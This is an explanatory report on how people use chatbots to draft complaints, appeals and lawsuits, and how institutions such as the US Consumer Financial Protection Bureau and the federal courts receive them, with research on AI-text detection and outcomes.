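# AI-drafted complaints, appeals and grievances, and how institutions receive them

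## How people seek redress, and what chatbots change

Redress is a remedy for a wrong: money, an apology, a corrected decision or a service put right. People seek it from companies, hospitals, employers, schools, government offices and courts, nearly all of which require them to start by writing something down. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have had a chatbot write their complaints about bank charges, appeals against benefit decisions, grievances at work or lawsuits. Such a document is AI-drafted if a chatbot wrote all or part of it at the request of the claimant (the person seeking redress), whether or not the claimant edited it. About 1% of requests to Google's Gemini chatbot concern dealings with government, according to a study cited in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026).

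### From complaint to court

Suppose a bank refuses to refund a card payment that its customer says she never authorised. She complains to the bank first. An employee decides the complaint using the bank's records and whatever she sends in, and judges it against the bank's terms, its policies and the law as the bank understands it. Complaining this way takes her little money or effort, but the person deciding works for the other party in the dispute.

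If the bank still refuses, she can usually turn to an outside body, though these bodies' powers vary. In Britain she would go to an ombudsman, an independent body that examines complaints after the organisation concerned has had a chance to answer. The Financial Ombudsman Service reads the papers from both sides, can ask the bank for more, and decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which is a looser test than strict law. If it finds the complaint justified in whole or in part, it upholds it. In the United States she could go to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that forwards complaints to the company for a response (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*). The bank in effect decides again, this time with a regulator watching. Success there means relief, a response that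 gives the customer money or another remedy.

Someone wrongly refused a welfare benefit follows a similar path. In many countries, the agency first reconsiders its decision, and then an independent tribunal or social court hears the case. Its members apply the entitlement rules in the legislation and can often reassess the evidence and question the claimant in person.

In court, a judge applies the law to evidence that the parties themselves bring. American federal courts are among the more demanding. According to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a federal complaint must include a basis for the court's jurisdiction, a legal theory, and facts that make the claim plausible. Filing one costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts, most of which accept a simple notice of what the dispute is about. State and municipal courts handle over 90% of American civil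 litigation, and a modest refund dispute would normally end up in one of them. Judges give a charitable reading to papers from self-represented litigants (people who go to court without a lawyer, "pro se" in American usage), but these litigants still do worse than represented ones, even in the same court and type of case.

A claimant has to assemble more of the case herself as she moves from the bank's own complaints process to an ombudsman and then to court. The bank already holds the transaction records, and an ombudsman can demand them, but a judge mostly works with what the claimant files.

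### What it costs to complain

Scholars of public administration call the effort and stress of dealing with an institution administrative burden. Schmitz and colleagues divide it into three kinds of cost, following Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2015). Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a right exists, whether one qualifies and what the rules require. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, writing letters, gathering supporting documents, using confusing websites and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress of explaining the same thing to one official after another, or of waiting without news.

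A chatbot makes it much easier to learn the rules, because it can restate a regulation in plain language and compare it with the user's circumstances. It also removes most of the labour of writing, and some of the dread. Much of the other work remains. A chatbot can tell the bank's customer what proof she needs, but it cannot supply a receipt she threw away or a witness who never existed. She still has to meet the deadline and, if there is a hearing, attend it and answer questions about a document she may not have written. Schmitz and colleagues expect AI agents, which can operate websites and track deadlines on their own, to take over more of these steps. In 87% of the 84 cases of strained public services they collected, however, AI contributed legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce, and people generally did the rest by hand.

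These costs explain why so many valid claims never reached anyone. On the simplest economic account, a person complains when the expected gain exceeds the cost (*p* × *B* > *c*), where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the value of winning and *c* the cost of trying. An even chance of recovering £80 is worth £40, and few people would give up three evenings for that, but more would spend ten minutes with a chatbot. Individuals do not calculate this neatly, and stigma and worry also hold them back, but Schmitz and colleagues argue that the account often describes whole populations well. They point to Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

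Institutions have come to depend on friction, which is anything that makes it harder to submit a complaint or claim, such as a fee, a length limit, an identity check or an in-person appointment. Some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. In the American federal courts, the share of civil cases brought without a lawyer stayed near 11% for two decades, through the Great Recession and several waves of new litigation. Shah and Levy read that stability as a sign that most people found it prohibitively hard to sue without a lawyer.

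A lower *c* encourages weak claims as well as sound ones. A claim for £4,000 with a one in a hundred chance of success has the same expected value, £40, as the sound claim for £80. Easier drafting makes both worth sending, but this calculation doesn't show which kind institutions will receive more of.

### From a rough account to a formal letter

The user typically types a few angry lines with dates and amounts and asks for a formal complaint. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, so the result resembles the formal complaints, solicitors' letters and templates in its training data. It has a heading, a chronology, numbered grounds, some statutes, a remedy and a deadline for reply.

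Liang and colleagues reproduced this process to generate samples of AI-drafted complaints. They had a model reduce real complaints to bullet points, then expand the points into a detailed, structured narrative. The model received no new information about the dispute between the two steps, so any detail that wasn't in the bullet points came from the model.

AI-drafted complaints tend to be long for several reasons. An extra page takes the user no extra work. In post-training, the stage after initial training, developers also adjust their models towards answers that human or automated graders prefer, and thorough, courteous, well-organised answers tend to score well. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) treats the recognisable style as a trait of post-trained models. Claimants also leave in weak arguments that a lawyer would cut, because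 they often cannot tell which ones are weak.

One measure of a complaint's legal tone is how often it cites legal sources. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined federal complaints that self-represented plaintiffs wrote without a court's template. Those whose style suggested AI had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others from the same period.

The process that makes a chatbot's writing fluent also produces errors. The model has not seen the bank's file, so it may fill gaps in the claimant's account with plausible details. It may apply the law of the wrong country, or produce a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case, law or quotation that does not exist. Chatbots that search the web can reduce errors by checking a rule before quoting it. But a claimant who turned to a chatbot because she did not know the law will find it hard to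 notice when the chatbot gets the law wrong.

The closest good evidence on quality comes from university admissions, where applicants also turn a personal history into a persuasive text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Grammar, style and clarity improved a lot after ChatGPT arrived. Substance, such as whether the essay answered the question, improved less, and some of that improvement began before then.

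### How researchers recognise AI-drafted text

Claimants seldom say that a chatbot helped them, so researchers infer it. A text is AI-flagged when a detector or statistical measure marks it as probably AI-drafted. The flag is a proxy for AI use, not proof of it.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero score one document at a time, using a neural network trained to tell human text from machine text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram's training pairs human samples with closely matching texts from a language model. This should push the network to learn style rather than subject matter.

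A false positive is a human text that a detector flags as AI. Researchers estimate the false-positive rate by running a detector on writing from before ChatGPT, and the rate varies widely between detectors. Shah and Levy ran Pangram on 800 federal complaints from 2019 to 2022, and it flagged one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 old web pages, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100% on the same texts.

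A detector's error rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. Isley and colleagues ran Pangram on admissions essays from before ChatGPT and found that it wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of them "AI" in any year. When they also counted its "mixed" label, the figure rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Each applicant had sent five essays, so between 6% and 12% of applicants had at least one wrongly flagged. False flags would accumulate in the same way if an institution screened every letter in a long correspondence.

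On their strict settings, the best detectors rarely flag text that no AI has touched, but a flag does not show how much the AI did, which is the larger problem. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, and had a model improve the prose. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Their instruction invited real rewriting, not just grammar corrections, but *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports a similar effect from "extremely minor" edits, with GPTZero flagging 65% of the texts and Pangram 43% after one model had made them. A claimant who wrote every sentence herself and asked an AI for a light polish can therefore get the same flag as one who typed two lines and pasted in the AI's output. In Karr and colleagues' test, software that disguises machine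 text also cut detection to below 4%. They call a detector's output weak evidence, which seems right for a single letter, and who wrote the letter doesn't affect whether the bank owes the refund.

Researchers can estimate how much of a body of texts is AI-written without judging any single text. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) count how often each word occurs in texts known to be human-written and in texts a model produced for the same task. They then treat word use in the new texts as a blend, (1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*, where *P* is the human pattern, *Q* is the machine pattern and *α* is the AI share. They estimate *α* by finding the value that best fits the words they observe.

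Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use a similar method that readers can check by hand. Based on the trend before ChatGPT, the word "these" would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%, of abstracts must have been AI-assisted.

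Such estimates can be wrong because people may pick up the vocabulary of chatbots or deliberately avoid it, and because heavily edited AI text goes undetected. When Liang and colleagues tested their method on consumer finance complaints with a known AI share of 10%, it estimated 12.2%. They still regard their real-world figures as a lower bound, because real users edit the text that chatbots produce.

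Cohen-Sasson's measure flags individual complaints by combining even sentence lengths, words typical of AI and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints crossed its threshold before chatbots existed, so only the increase since then, equal to 13.9% of the freely written complaints, suggests AI use. Any comparison of flagged with unflagged complaints therefore includes some unaided writers in the flagged group and some chatbot users in the unflagged group.

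### Volume, chances and workload

Chatbots make complaints easier to draft, which can change how many people complain, how well a given claim does, and how much work falls on those who must read the complaints. Each of these effects needs separate evidence.

Volume is the easiest to count, but its causes are the hardest to establish because chatbots reached everyone at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Shah and Levy concede this about the rise in federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that their paper cannot prove that AI caused the rise. Some of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues chart began before ChatGPT was released.

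The main risk in judging how AI affects a claimant's chances is the selection effect, where outcomes differ because of who uses AI and for which claims, rather than because AI changed the claim. In the admissions study, each AI-flagged essay was associated with a 7.7-point lower chance of admission before adjustment, and a 1.5-point lower chance after Isley and colleagues adjusted for some 400 facts about the applicants. Part of the remaining gap may come from the readers, since admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality. That programme forbade AI, so the penalty may not apply at a complaints desk. The number of successful claimants can also rise without any change in each claimant's chances. If twice as many people sue and the same small fraction win, twice as many people win. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings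 But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Levy as doubting that this amounts to greater access to justice.

An institution's workload depends on the length of submissions as well as their number. Flooding occurs when AI use increases the number or complexity of submissions and this strains the institution receiving them. A cap on submissions per person limits the number but doesn't prevent someone from sending a forty-page letter. The usual measures of delay can also miss the strain. Shah and Levy found that federal court cases without a lawyer took no longer to finish than before, but the average number of filings, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of each case rose from 16.9 before ChatGPT to 23.3 by mid-2025.

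## Consumer finance complaints in the United States

The best evidence that AI drafting helps claimants comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Until August 2026, the bureau published many claimants' accounts of what went wrong, known as narratives, with the companies' responses, so researchers could estimate which narratives were AI-drafted and compare their outcomes with those of the others. Complaints to the bureau rose from 352,400 in 2019 to more than 6.6 million in 2025, and people disagree about how much of the rise chatbots caused.

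### How a complaint works

A claimant can complain online, by phone or by post. She selects a product and an issue, names the company and describes the problem. The bureau does not verify her account. It forwards the complaint to the company, which decides what to do about it. In 97% of cases the bureau forwards the complaint within a day, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The company normally has 15 days to reply to her and the bureau, or 60 if it sends an interim explanation first.

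The company also chooses the category under which the bureau records the result. "Closed with monetary relief" means the claimant got money. "Closed with non-monetary relief" covers other remedies, such as a corrected credit report or an end to a debt collector's calls. "Closed with explanation" means the claimant got reasons but no remedy. A company can also return a complaint without deciding it, for instance because it suspects fraud or thinks an unauthorised third party sent it.

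Credit reporting made up 88% of complaints in 2025. Most of these concerned Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus, which compile the records of borrowing and repayment that lenders consult. Companies reported relief in 40% of credit reporting complaints, but almost never paid money. In statistics covering all products, "relief" therefore usually means that a company changed a credit report. Credit card companies paid money in 12% of cases and offered another remedy in 19%, compared with 2% and 3% for mortgage companies. Across all products, companies reported paying about $105 million, or roughly $16 per complaint.

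### How much of the text is AI-assisted

Liang and colleagues applied their word-frequency method to 687,241 complaint narratives from January 2022 to August 2024. They used complaints from 2021 as the baseline for human writing and estimated the AI share in samples of up to 2,000 narratives a month. Their estimate was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, which must be error. It rose to 15.3% by August 2023, then much more slowly to 17.7% by August 2024. These are shares of the text, so they could reflect some complaints written entirely by a chatbot or a larger number written partly by one.

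By 2024 the share was higher in highly urbanised areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). It was also slightly higher in areas with fewer university graduates (19.9% against 17.4%), and this difference persisted within urban areas. Because new technology has usually spread first among better-educated people, Liang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may help to equalise consumer advocacy. However, the figures are for ZIP codes (American postcodes), so they cannot show which residents used AI. State estimates ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, though some of that spread is probably due to small samples. California and New York, which had far more complaints, were at 17.4% and 16.6%.

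A stricter count by Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, gives a lower figure. They ran a commercial detector on 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 and counted only those it scored as at least 99% likely to be AI-drafted. By March 2024 these made up 9.8% of the total. Both series are now more than two years old, and neither covers 2025, when the number of complaints doubled.

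### Whether AI drafting wins relief

Shin and colleagues compared the AI-flagged complaints with those that the detector scored at 5% or below, excluding those with scores in between. Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief for 49.3% of the AI-flagged complaints and 39.9% of the low-scoring ones.

A selection effect can make such a gap larger or smaller than the actual effect of AI drafting. Suppose that AI drafting adds 7 percentage points to anyone's chance of relief, and that people who write unaided get relief 40% of the time.

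| Who uses AI | Their chance without AI | Their chance with AI | Unaided writers' chance | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People much like everyone else | 40% | 47% | 40% | 7 points |
| People who struggle to explain their case | 34% | 41% | 40% | 1 point |
| People with easier kinds of claim | 46% | 53% | 40% | 13 points |

The true benefit is the same in every row, but a researcher who saw only the results would estimate it at anywhere from 1 to 13 points.

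Something like the last row seems to have inflated the raw gap. When Shin and colleagues adjusted for date and about 200 issue types, the advantage shrank to the equivalent of roughly 5 points, which suggests that AI users brought more of the kinds of complaint that companies tend to grant. The records do not show how well a person writes unaided or how good her evidence is, so Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables to deal with such hidden differences.

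An instrumental variable makes people more likely to use AI but has no other connection with the outcome. A lottery for free chatbot subscriptions would be ideal. Suppose that winners were 10 percentage points more likely than losers to use AI, and 0.7 points more likely to get relief. The prize could only have helped the people who used AI because they won, so AI must have raised their chances of relief by 0.7 / 0.10 = 7 points.

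Because AI use was not randomly assigned, Shin and colleagues relied on two measures of each claimant's ZIP code, both from survey data for 2017–2021. One was the share of households with internet access, which makes a chatbot easier to use. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, who may have more to gain from help with writing. Both measures predicted complaints flagged as AI-drafted, even after adjustment for local income, education and employment.

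They first predicted how likely each complaint was to be AI-drafted, using the two instruments and the other recorded facts. The difference between this prediction and the detector's result, called the residual, represents the unrecorded reasons someone did or didn't use AI. They then estimated the chance of relief based on both AI use and the residual, adjusting for the month, state, product, issue and a numerical summary of the narrative's meaning. They estimated that AI use raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.9 to 8.9).

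The residual pointed to what Shin and colleagues call negative selection: among people with similar recorded circumstances, those who used AI would have been less likely than non-users to get relief without it, as in the second row of the table. They conclude that AI acts as an equaliser and gives the largest gains to people who would otherwise struggle. Their result supports the claim that such people use AI more, but it does not show that each of them gains more from it than a confident writer would.

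### How far to trust the estimate

The method assumes that the two facts about a ZIP code affect relief only through AI use. That assumption could fail if, for example, areas with many non-English speakers also have different banks or busier credit repair firms. Shin and colleagues checked 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found no statistically significant link between either fact and relief.

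The test result is only mildly reassuring. AI-flagged complaints never exceeded a tenth of the total, so the instruments can have had only a slight effect on relief through AI. The test's margin of error was several times larger than that effect, so it could have missed a confounding influence bigger than the effect itself.

The interval is also surprisingly narrow. The instruments explain very little of who used AI, so an ordinary instrumental-variable estimate would be extremely uncertain. Yet this interval spans only four points, and the estimated effect is almost identical whether the calculation uses internet access, language or both. Much of the precision probably comes from the assumed form of the statistical model, not from differences between places. The 6.9-point estimate is better read as a careful comparison of similar complaints than as the result of a natural experiment.

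Which company receives the complaint also matters. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 176,942 complaints about bank accounts and found that the company's identity predicted its response better than the issue, the state or the type of account. Bank of America typically paid money in 30% to 50% of cases, and Capital One generally in fewer than 15%. The main models in the AI study do not adjust for the company, so they would overstate the effect of AI drafting if people who used it tended to complain about more generous companies.

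### Experiments with the same facts

Shin and colleagues also ran experiments in which the facts of a complaint stayed the same and only the writing changed. They first ran a pilot study to check whether ordinary people's judgements resembled companies' decisions. The 216 participants imagined that they handled complaints, read real ones from before 2022, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Complaints that had won money averaged 4.75, compared with 4.20 for the others.

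In a second pilot, 212 people said what they would most like AI to improve in a complaint, and the top answers were clarity, coherence and professionalism. Shin and colleagues then had ChatGPT write three edited versions of each of 20 real complaints, one to improve each quality. A third pilot, with 490 people, confirmed that every kind of edit improved all three qualities.

The main experiments used the same rating scale. Nobody told the participants which complaints ChatGPT had edited.

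| Participants | Edited versions | Rise in rating, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | Clearer, more coherent or more professional | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 303 graduates with experience in finance | The same texts | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 406 people with experience in finance | Clearer, but no longer than the originals | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

The first two effects are more than half as large as the pilot's gap between complaints that had won money and those that had not. The effect was smaller in an experiment where the edited and original texts were equally long. Part of the effect may therefore come from length, although that experiment also used different complaints and edited them only for clarity.

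The participants had no account records to consult and no employer's money to protect, and a rating is easier to change than a decision about a refund. They also judged whether to pay money, while most relief in the bureau's data is non-monetary. Even so, the experiments are better evidence that presentation alone can sway a reader than the ZIP code analysis is, because they used random assignment. Besides polished writing, chatbots give real users legal arguments, a specific demand and sometimes invented details, and the experiments did not test how those affect the result.

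### What relief proves

Relief does not prove that a claim was valid, since a company may refund a small fee because an investigation would cost more. It may also reject a sound claim because its staff misread the file. If staff respond to tone, AI drafting will help some weak claims as well as strong ones, and people with good claims who write poorly will still lose out. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, and that the CFPB build drafting help into its own complaint form.

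Companies record relief inconsistently. In June 2026 the CFPB said companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief, and issued a new manual to standardise them. According to its annual report, companies sometimes record only an explanation even when the claimant also got a remedy. Relief rates also change for reasons unrelated to how complaints are written. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Broken CFPB Has Abandoned the United States* puts the relief rate in Alabama at 49% before a change in the bureau's leadership and 35% after. The number of complaints more than doubled over the same period, so the new leadership may not be the whole explanation.

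The advantage of a well-presented complaint may shrink as more people submit one. If staff have a fixed budget for goodwill payments and favour the best-written complaints, one claimant gains only at another's expense, and nobody gains once every complaint is polished. But if clear writing helps staff find errors they would otherwise miss, the benefit can last. In the first two experiments, three quarters of the texts were edited versions, and these still did better, so the effect does not seem to depend on polish being rare. However, the complaint data end in March 2024, when companies were unlikely to be screening for AI text. Staff who now recognise the style may discount it, as the admissions officers did, and companies that use models to decide complaints may reward different qualities.

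### Why complaints rose

In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) attributes a fivefold rise by September 2026 to ordinary people using AI and denies that fraud drove it. Chen gives no starting date for the rise. Chen cites Schmitz's research, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data don't support any causal or quantitative claim about AI's impact.

According to the bureau's annual report, complaints nearly tripled to 994,000 between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They then rose to 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025.

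The share of complaint text written by AI gives a rough indication of how much chatbots contributed to the growth in complaints. Complaints increased by about 1.5 million between 2023 and 2024. If chatbots had written all the additional complaints, the AI share should have risen above half. Liang and colleagues found that it rose only from 15.3% to 17.7% in the year to August 2024. Their method misses some AI text, and they could study only the narratives that consumers had agreed to publish, but these gaps seem unlikely to hide so large a change. AI drafting therefore probably accounts for a minority of the growth in 2024. Chatbots might still have prompted some people to complain in their own words, and no comparable figures exist for 2025.

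The growth also varied by product. Compared with the monthly average for the previous two years, credit reporting complaints rose by 182% in 2025, complaints about checking accounts (current accounts) by 69%, and those about general-purpose credit cards by 38%. A chatbot can draft a letter about a bank fee as easily as one about a credit report, so something particular to credit reporting must explain most of the difference. Even the rise in account complaints has possible causes other than chatbots. Complaints spiked in early 2025 after the bureau publicised several enforcement cases, and American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes TikTok scams that cited the bureau's lawsuit against the payment network Zelle.

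Part of the explanation is how the CFPB counts complaints. A claimant can name up to four companies in one session, and each receives a separate complaint. Someone who disputes one debt with three credit bureaus and the lender adds four to the total. The form has allowed this since 2017, but the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) notes that people now submit more complaints per session and return more often. It also names credit repair firms, which charge customers to get damaging entries removed from their credit reports, and social media personalities who give financial advice. The report says language models and AI agents complicate matters, but does not estimate their share.

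Others explain the rise in complaints differently. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions growing awareness of the bureau and household budgets too tight to overlook a wrongful charge. The Consumer Federation of America argues that financial companies have become less responsive and their customers more frustrated.

### Template letters and credit repair

Many of the complaints are copies. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, published in August 2026 on a blog about financial fraud, used Anthropic's Claude to analyze 3.8 million narratives. The share that matched another narrative word for word rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025. The most common text, a privacy notice citing the federal credit reporting statute, appeared 93,287 times starting in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. About a third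 of those copies contained the same grammatical mistake. Sellers on Etsy and Gumroad offered the text in packages for $5 to $15.

People can copy a complaint letter without using a chatbot, but a chatbot can also write the letter they copy. One narrative from February 2024 describes identity theft in the style of a novel, with "unseen hands" that came "like a thief in the night". Another 5,097 claimants sent the same story over the next 309 days. The prose is much like a chatbot's. If a chatbot did write it, a detector would flag more than 5,000 complaints that came from a single AI draft, even though the people who sent them may never have used AI themselves.

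Such copying complicates research on AI drafting. According to Frank on Fraud, template letters ended in non-monetary relief 45.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% for complaints in general. The templates dispute credit reports, where such relief is common, so the higher rate does not show that the wording worked. If detectors flagged many templates as AI-written, some of the apparent benefit of AI may come from the type of dispute or the methods of credit repair firms. Adjusting for a narrative's meaning, as Shin and colleagues did, should remove only part of this problem. The templates also cluster in certain ZIP codes in Texas, Florida and Georgia, and similar clusters could explain some of the local differences in AI use that Liang and colleagues found.

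The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, claims that 95 to 98 percent of complaints about the credit bureaus come from credit repair organisations. The returns that companies made to the CFPB in 2025 fall far short of confirming this. Companies sent back 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud and 63,200 because of an unauthorised third party, about 8% and 1% of those they received. A single credit bureau made over 90% of the fraud returns, so the 8% may reflect that bureau's practice more than claimants' behaviour. These counts would miss credit repair firms that hide their involvement, so the true share could be much higher. A copied letter is poor evidence either way, because someone with a genuine error on her credit report can also buy a template.

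The most plausible explanation is that credit repair and copied letters caused much of the rise, that repeat and multiple submissions contributed, and that chatbots added an amount nobody has measured.

### How companies and the bureau have reacted

The credit bureaus have become slower to reply. By mid-2025 all three were taking more than 50 days on average, close to the 60-day limit. They also rely on templates of their own, and the CFPB found replies that they had sent more than 1,000 times each in nearly identical words. So someone who uses a chatbot to write a detailed, personal complaint may get a form letter back.

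In February 2026, the CFPB put three pages of notices in front of its complaint form, as Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reported. The notices tell people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. Even people with mortgage complaints see them. The Consumer Federation of America objects that the notices will intimidate people who need help.

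In June the bureau announced that anyone creating an online account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and that third parties must disclose their involvement. It also plans to check postal addresses, and is considering a new category that would let companies return complaints from people who appear to abuse the process. None of these measures screens for AI-drafted text. Identity checks make it harder to send thousands of complaints in other people's names, but someone with a mobile phone who uses a chatbot to draft her own complaint can pass them in a minute or two.

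The bureau stopped publishing complaint narratives on 14 August 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). The bureau argued that the narratives were unverified, one-sided and liable to mislead the public. Older narratives remain in its online reading room, so researchers can still measure AI drafting during the surge of 2025. To study complaints made since the new checks, they would have to request the text from the bureau.

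## Lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts

A federal judge tests a complaint against the law, often before the other side has answered, whereas the CFPB forwards complaints to companies whether or not they make legal sense. Since chatbots became common, the number of people who sue in federal court without a lawyer has nearly doubled. Their overall results have barely changed, but judges have dismissed the complaints that look AI-drafted more often than the others.

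### What a complaint has to contain

A complaint must first show that the court has jurisdiction, either because the claim arises under federal law or because the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The bank customer with the unauthorised card payment would need a claim under a federal consumer statute, because her loss is too small to meet the $75,000 threshold.

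She must then give a legal theory and enough facts to make the claim plausible, a standard the Supreme Court set in rulings in 2007 and 2009. Judges may disregard legal conclusions that a plaintiff presents as facts, so "The bank violated its statutory duties" adds almost nothing. It helps her more to write that she reported the payment on 3 March and that the bank refused a refund on 20 March without investigating. A chatbot can draft the legal conclusions, but she has to supply the dates and what the bank told her.

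Since *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), judges have had to read self-represented litigants' papers generously. They may overlook technical defects, but they can't supply missing facts. In *Strege v. Minnesota Supreme Court*, a federal court restated this standard, then found no coherent claim in an 84-page complaint that touched on nuclear missiles, religion and space travel.

A plaintiff who cannot afford the $405 fee can say so under penalty of perjury and ask to file without paying in advance. For these plaintiffs, the fee was a smaller obstacle than writing the complaint. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs' cases with such a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. This implies that only about a quarter of the additional cases involved a waiver, so most of the growth came from people who could pay.

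### Where the growth came from

Shah and Levy counted civil cases in all 94 federal district courts, leaving out prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. The courts' fiscal year ends in September.

| Fiscal year | Cases without a lawyer | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

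A second set of court records shows higher shares, about 14% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025, but a rise of similar size. Press reports sometimes give a much larger figure. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* says self-represented litigants bring about a third of new federal suits and appeals. That figure is probably larger because it includes prisoners.

In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release. Afterward it rose by about three points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. There was no statistically significant jump at the release itself, which fits a technology that people took up over several years.

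Almost all the new cases were brought by plaintiffs without a lawyer. Such cases rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

In all but six states, more cases were filed without a lawyer in fiscal 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT. Vermont had the most extreme increase, from about 45 filings a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new filings asked a judge to make the immigration agency decide a delayed application. Applicants had shared instructions online for suing in Vermont, which has a small, fast court. The writer of one Reddit guide had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. Shah and Levy consider these cases legitimate because each applicant had a real application pending. The Vermont cases are also the clearest sign that AI drafting helped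 start lawsuits, although the shared instructions and the choice of court mattered too.

Nationally, the self-represented share rose sharply in what Shah and Levy call simple case types and barely moved in complex ones. They ranked 86 types by how often people had sued or defended themselves without a lawyer before AI, then split the list so that each half held about the same number of cases. Civil rights (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%) fell in the simple half, and insurance (5%) and patents (3%) in the complex half. The split also reflects how routine the drafting is. The courts publish fill-in complaint forms for case types that make up 63% of the simple half. Cases that take specialist knowledge to start, such as patent suits, make up 11% of the complex half and 1% of the simple half. Cases that ask a judge to review an earlier decision make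 up 30% of the complex half and 6% of the simple half. But because the ranking uses past self-representation, almost any cause of more self-representation, not only AI, would show up mainly in the simple half.

The two papers disagree about immigration and benefit cases. In their conclusion, Shah and Levy list both among the categories with the largest increases, yet their own ranking puts Social Security appeals and most immigration actions in the complex half. Cohen-Sasson, who measured each category separately, found that the self-represented share fell by 3.7 points in immigration cases and 2.3 points in Social Security cases. The number of self-represented cases can rise while their share falls, as happened in Vermont, if lawyers' filings grow faster. Social Security appeals require the plaintiff to find a legal error in an existing record, so a well-told account of events is less useful.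 Cohen-Sasson's figures are the better guide for these two categories.

### Who decides to sue

Shah and Levy offer a simple model of the decision. A person can hire a lawyer, sue alone or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth zero. Someone who sues will hire a lawyer if the price, *p*, is no higher than *V*, the lawyer's value to that person:

*V* = (expected recovery with a lawyer − expected recovery alone) + cost of doing the work oneself

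A chatbot lowers *V* by reducing the work and perhaps improving the result. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer costs $7,000 and a chatbot cuts the cost of doing the work oneself from $2,000 to $800.

| Person | With a lawyer | Alone, without a chatbot | Alone, with a chatbot | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $6,000 − $7,000 = −$1,000 | $1,500 − $2,000 = −$500 | $1,500 − $800 = $700 | She would have done nothing and now sues alone |
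| Ben | $12,000 − $7,000 = $5,000 | $6,000 − $2,000 = $4,000 | $6,000 − $800 = $5,200 | He would have hired a lawyer and now sues alone |

For Ben, *V* falls from $8,000 to $6,800, which is below the lawyer's price. If 5% of the people suing in a category of cases valued a lawyer at between $7,000 and $8,200, the chatbot would raise the share who represent themselves by five percentage points. In patent cases, a lawyer is worth far more than the price to almost everyone, so few people would switch.

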